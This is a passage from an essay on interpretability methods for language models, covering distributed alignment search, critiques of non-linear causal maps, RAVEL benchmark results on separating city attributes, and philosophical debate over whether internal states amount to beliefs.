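$$5\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}+1\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\-0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3.8\\3.4\end{pmatrix}$$

Both numbers have changed, and neither equals the Colosseum's. Copying only the Colosseum's first number would give (3, 1), with location 2.6 and material 1.8, which mixes the two properties.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such directions automatically. It uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the vector space that makes the results of interchange interventions agree with the symbolic model. The score is the share of interventions on new examples that give the predicted output.

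Geiger and colleagues report a match between an algorithm and a small network that determines whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for instance whether the objects within each pair match. The algorithm is the obvious one, which checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. The researchers couldn't find sets of neurons that held these two results, but they could locate the results after rotating the network's activation space.

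### When the mapping does the work

DAS learns its rotation in order to pass the test, so a good score could partly reflect the power of the search. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that it can then fit any algorithm to any network under five conditions:

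- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network and the algorithm give the same answers when nobody intervenes.

The proof uses a map complicated enough to identify each prompt from its vector. For each intervention, the map can then supply a vector that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. This works for any network that has a different vector for every prompt and can produce each answer. The problem is the same as with Putnam's rock, except that here the predictions about interventions are also correct.

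Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In their main language test, a text mentions two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm they tried to match to the model has one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, this algorithm fitted Pythia language models perfectly even when they were untrained and their weights were random. It could also be fitted to the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

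Simpler maps were more informative. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly at every step, including before training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues say this makes the linear result look more trustworthy, but that they can't formally justify this intuition.

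A test may miss a real representation if it restricts the maps, but it is uninformative if it allows any map. A researcher with a powerful enough map could probably find the single location variable even in a network never trained on text about the Eiffel Tower.

### What the restrictions cost

The strictest proposal allows only sets of neurons, which is close to Chalmers's demand for separate physical parts. But this restriction would have missed the verdicts in the equality network, and trained networks usually spread information over many neurons.

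The usual compromise is to allow rotations or other linear maps. This assumes that networks store variables along directions, which is sometimes false. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which a vector's direction encodes a symbol and its size encodes the symbol's position. As of 2025, they knew of no such non-linear variable in a large pretrained language model. However, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods located causal variables substantially better in a competition that year. These methods may have found something that linear methods miss, or their maps may have computed more of the variable themselves. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

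Linear maps can also find variables that a model doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens. One direction in a model's activations may separate two kinds of input, while an unrelated direction affects the output. A map that links the two directions makes it look as though the model itself uses the difference between the inputs to choose the output.

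One study used a made-up grammar rule in which men take singular verbs and women take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Pythia 1B doesn't follow this rule, but a rotation combined with a linear map on two dimensions found a variable that seemed to implement it. The same method found an apparent "carry the one" variable for two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Yet deleting those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them. For pure rotations, the study offers only a theorem showing that such false variables are possible under stricter conditions.

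Deleting the supposed location variable would be a useful check in the Eiffel Tower test too. If the model still gives the right city, country and language afterwards, it probably wasn't relying on that variable. But networks sometimes compensate for missing parts, so correct answers after the deletion don't prove that the model wasn't using the variable before.

Another restriction is to require the map to work on cases that weren't used to fit it. In the test with people's names, the non-linear maps failed when the new texts used different names, which is a good reason to fit the map on some landmarks and test it on others. But the maps did work on new texts with familiar names, so passing on new examples isn't enough unless they differ in the right way. The requirement may also be too strict for facts. If a model stores each landmark's location differently, a map fitted to the Colosseum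 and the Louvre won't find the Eiffel Tower's location, even though the model stores it.

Researchers could also penalise complicated maps, but nobody has a principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. Geiger and colleagues discuss a more philosophical restriction, inspired by Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation", which would allow only interventions on states that already represent something. This might exclude the trick maps, but it would be circular here because the test is supposed to help establish whether the state represents the tower's location.

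None of these restrictions is enough on its own. A linear map would be much better evidence than a high score alone if it worked on unseen landmarks, failed on an untrained copy of the network, and picked out something the model needed to produce its output.

### RAVEL and the attributes of a city

The closest large experiment to the Eiffel Tower test is in *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether interpretability methods can change one attribute of a city inside Llama 2 7B without changing the others. The attributes are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. For example, one test inserts part of the model's state for Tokyo into a run on Paris. If that part represents only the continent, the model should now place Paris in Asia but still say that people there speak French.

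They measured how often the target attribute took the new value and how often the other attributes kept their old ones. Ordinary DAS learned only to change the target, while a version called MDAS also learned to leave the rest alone. These are the percentages for cities that the methods hadn't seen in training:

| Target attribute | Method | Target changed | Other attributes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
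| Country | DAS | 83.8 | 30.1 |
| Country | MDAS | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | DAS | 74.0 | 36.3 |
| Language | MDAS | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Continent | DAS | 86.4 | 67.3 |
| Continent | MDAS | 69.2 | 92.1 |

Llama 2 seems to hold many of a city's attributes in partly separate form, at least by layer 16 of 32. Changing the country with DAS usually changed other attributes too, which looks like the effect of a single location that feeds every answer. But MDAS often changed the country while leaving most of the others alone, which shouldn't be possible if all the answers still depended on one variable at that layer.

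None of the five supervised methods could fully separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, although language and continent could be separated. Country and language might change together because the model represents both with a shared variable, or because it learned two associations whose values nearly always occur together.

The results also vary by layer. For the country, the share of other attributes that MDAS left unchanged rose from about 50% at layer 8 to about 80% at layer 16. This could be because the model starts with something like a location and derives separate attributes from it, or because the attributes were separate all along and became easier to isolate in later layers.

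RAVEL's overall score is the average of the two measures, so it counts joint changes as failures. A knowledge base that stored a city's country and language on separate lines would get a perfect score, but one that derived the language from the country would score lower, because changing the country would also change the language. A high score is therefore evidence that a method can separate the attributes, but a low one doesn't show that the model lacks anything a symbolic system has.

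The average should also be compared with a baseline. An intervention that did nothing would score about 50%, because it would keep nearly all the other attributes but almost never change the target. MDAS scored 73.4% on unseen cities but only 60.1% across all five kinds of entity in RAVEL, which include verbs and occupations. Replacing the whole vector scored 40.5%.

Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features without using labels, scored 48.6%, slightly worse than doing nothing. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) likewise found that none of three autoencoders separated a city's country from its continent as well as DAS did, and only one did as well as selecting neurons.

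Two benchmarks from 2025 include RAVEL. In one of them, *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found that DAS was best at locating causal variables across their tasks and that sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) explains that half of the RAVEL pairs in this benchmark ask about the attribute that the intervention should change. An intervention that changes nothing would therefore again get about half of the pairs right.

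The other benchmark, *SAEBench* (2025), uses RAVEL to test sparse autoencoders and trains a mask to choose which features to swap. Using this method, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a score of 71.7% for one set of autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B. The swaps changed the target attribute 69.8% of the time and left the other attribute unchanged 73.6% of the time. The trained mask makes this score hard to compare with the earlier 48.6%, but the score suggests that sparse features can separate facts better than the first results implied.

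These benchmarks mainly rank interpretability methods. To learn whether a model has one location variable, researchers would have to reward joint changes in city, country and language, penalise changes in unrelated facts such as building material, and then try to separate the three answers at every layer.

### Would a perfect match settle what the states mean?

Interchange interventions compare structures, so they can't rule out reading the triples as statements about numbers. Geiger and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the inputs and outputs already have meanings, then using the causal roles of the states in between to work out what those states represent. For a language model, this means assuming the word "Paris" in its inputs and outputs already refers to Paris.

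Even with that assumption, more than one interpretation can fit. Suppose a model places the Paris Las Vegas hotel in France. Its location variable may wrongly hold Paris, or the variable may stand for the city that people most associate with a building, which would make Paris correct. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we might still prefer an interpretation that is simpler, or one that the system moves towards when it corrects its errors, but these reasons don't come from the causal match.

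The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* objects more generally to Chalmers's hope of listing a model's beliefs. It starts from interpretivism, the view that a system believes whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour and internal organisation attributes to it. Following W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, it argues that several incompatible interpretations could be equally good. A list of the model's beliefs would then depend partly on who drew it up, however much we knew about the model's internals.

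One way to avoid this problem, which the abstract mentions, is to reject interpretivism. Teleosemantic theories do this by holding that a state's content depends partly on its history, so two interpretations that fit the present system equally well need not be equally correct. The other way is to add strict constraints, such as ideal rationality, but real language models often fall short of that.

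A more modest reply may be enough for a comparison with triples. The inner workings of a knowledge base don't determine the meaning of in(Eiffel-Tower, Paris) either. If exactly the same interpretations fit the triple and the model's state, this indeterminacy is no reason to say they differ in meaning. They could still differ in how they came to be connected to the tower.

### Does internal evidence need behaviour?

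Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers can't identify a belief just by looking inside a model. Their main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it as a basis for action. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while preparing the defence, whatever she believes. Similarly, a model helping with a novel could accept, for the story, that the Eiffel Tower has moved to Rome.

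A probe might classify a statement as true whether it is believed or only accepted. Friedman and Duede would vary the situation to tell belief from acceptance. Beliefs should stay much the same across contexts and respond to evidence, whereas what someone accepts can change with the practical stakes.

Goldstein and Levinstein, quoted by Friedman and Duede, reply that we have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but "perfect internal access" to them. Friedman and Duede answer that even perfect access may be neither necessary nor sufficient, because we still need to know how the system behaves in different surroundings.

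A label on an internal state does need support from behaviour, but this objection is weaker against interchange interventions than against probes, because an interchange intervention always ends with something the model does. Behavioural evidence alone is not enough either, since Block's lookup table could give all the right answers without any reusable representation of the Eiffel Tower.

But the short questions in the Eiffel Tower test are probably too narrow. After inserting the model's internal state for the Colosseum's location, a researcher could also ask the model to plan a walk from the Louvre to the tower, give it evidence that the tower is in Paris, and ask it to separate fact from fiction. If the model answered "Rome", "Italy" and "Italian" but still planned a short walk along the Seine, the inserted state would control a few answers about the tower's location but would not do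 everything a belief about it should do.
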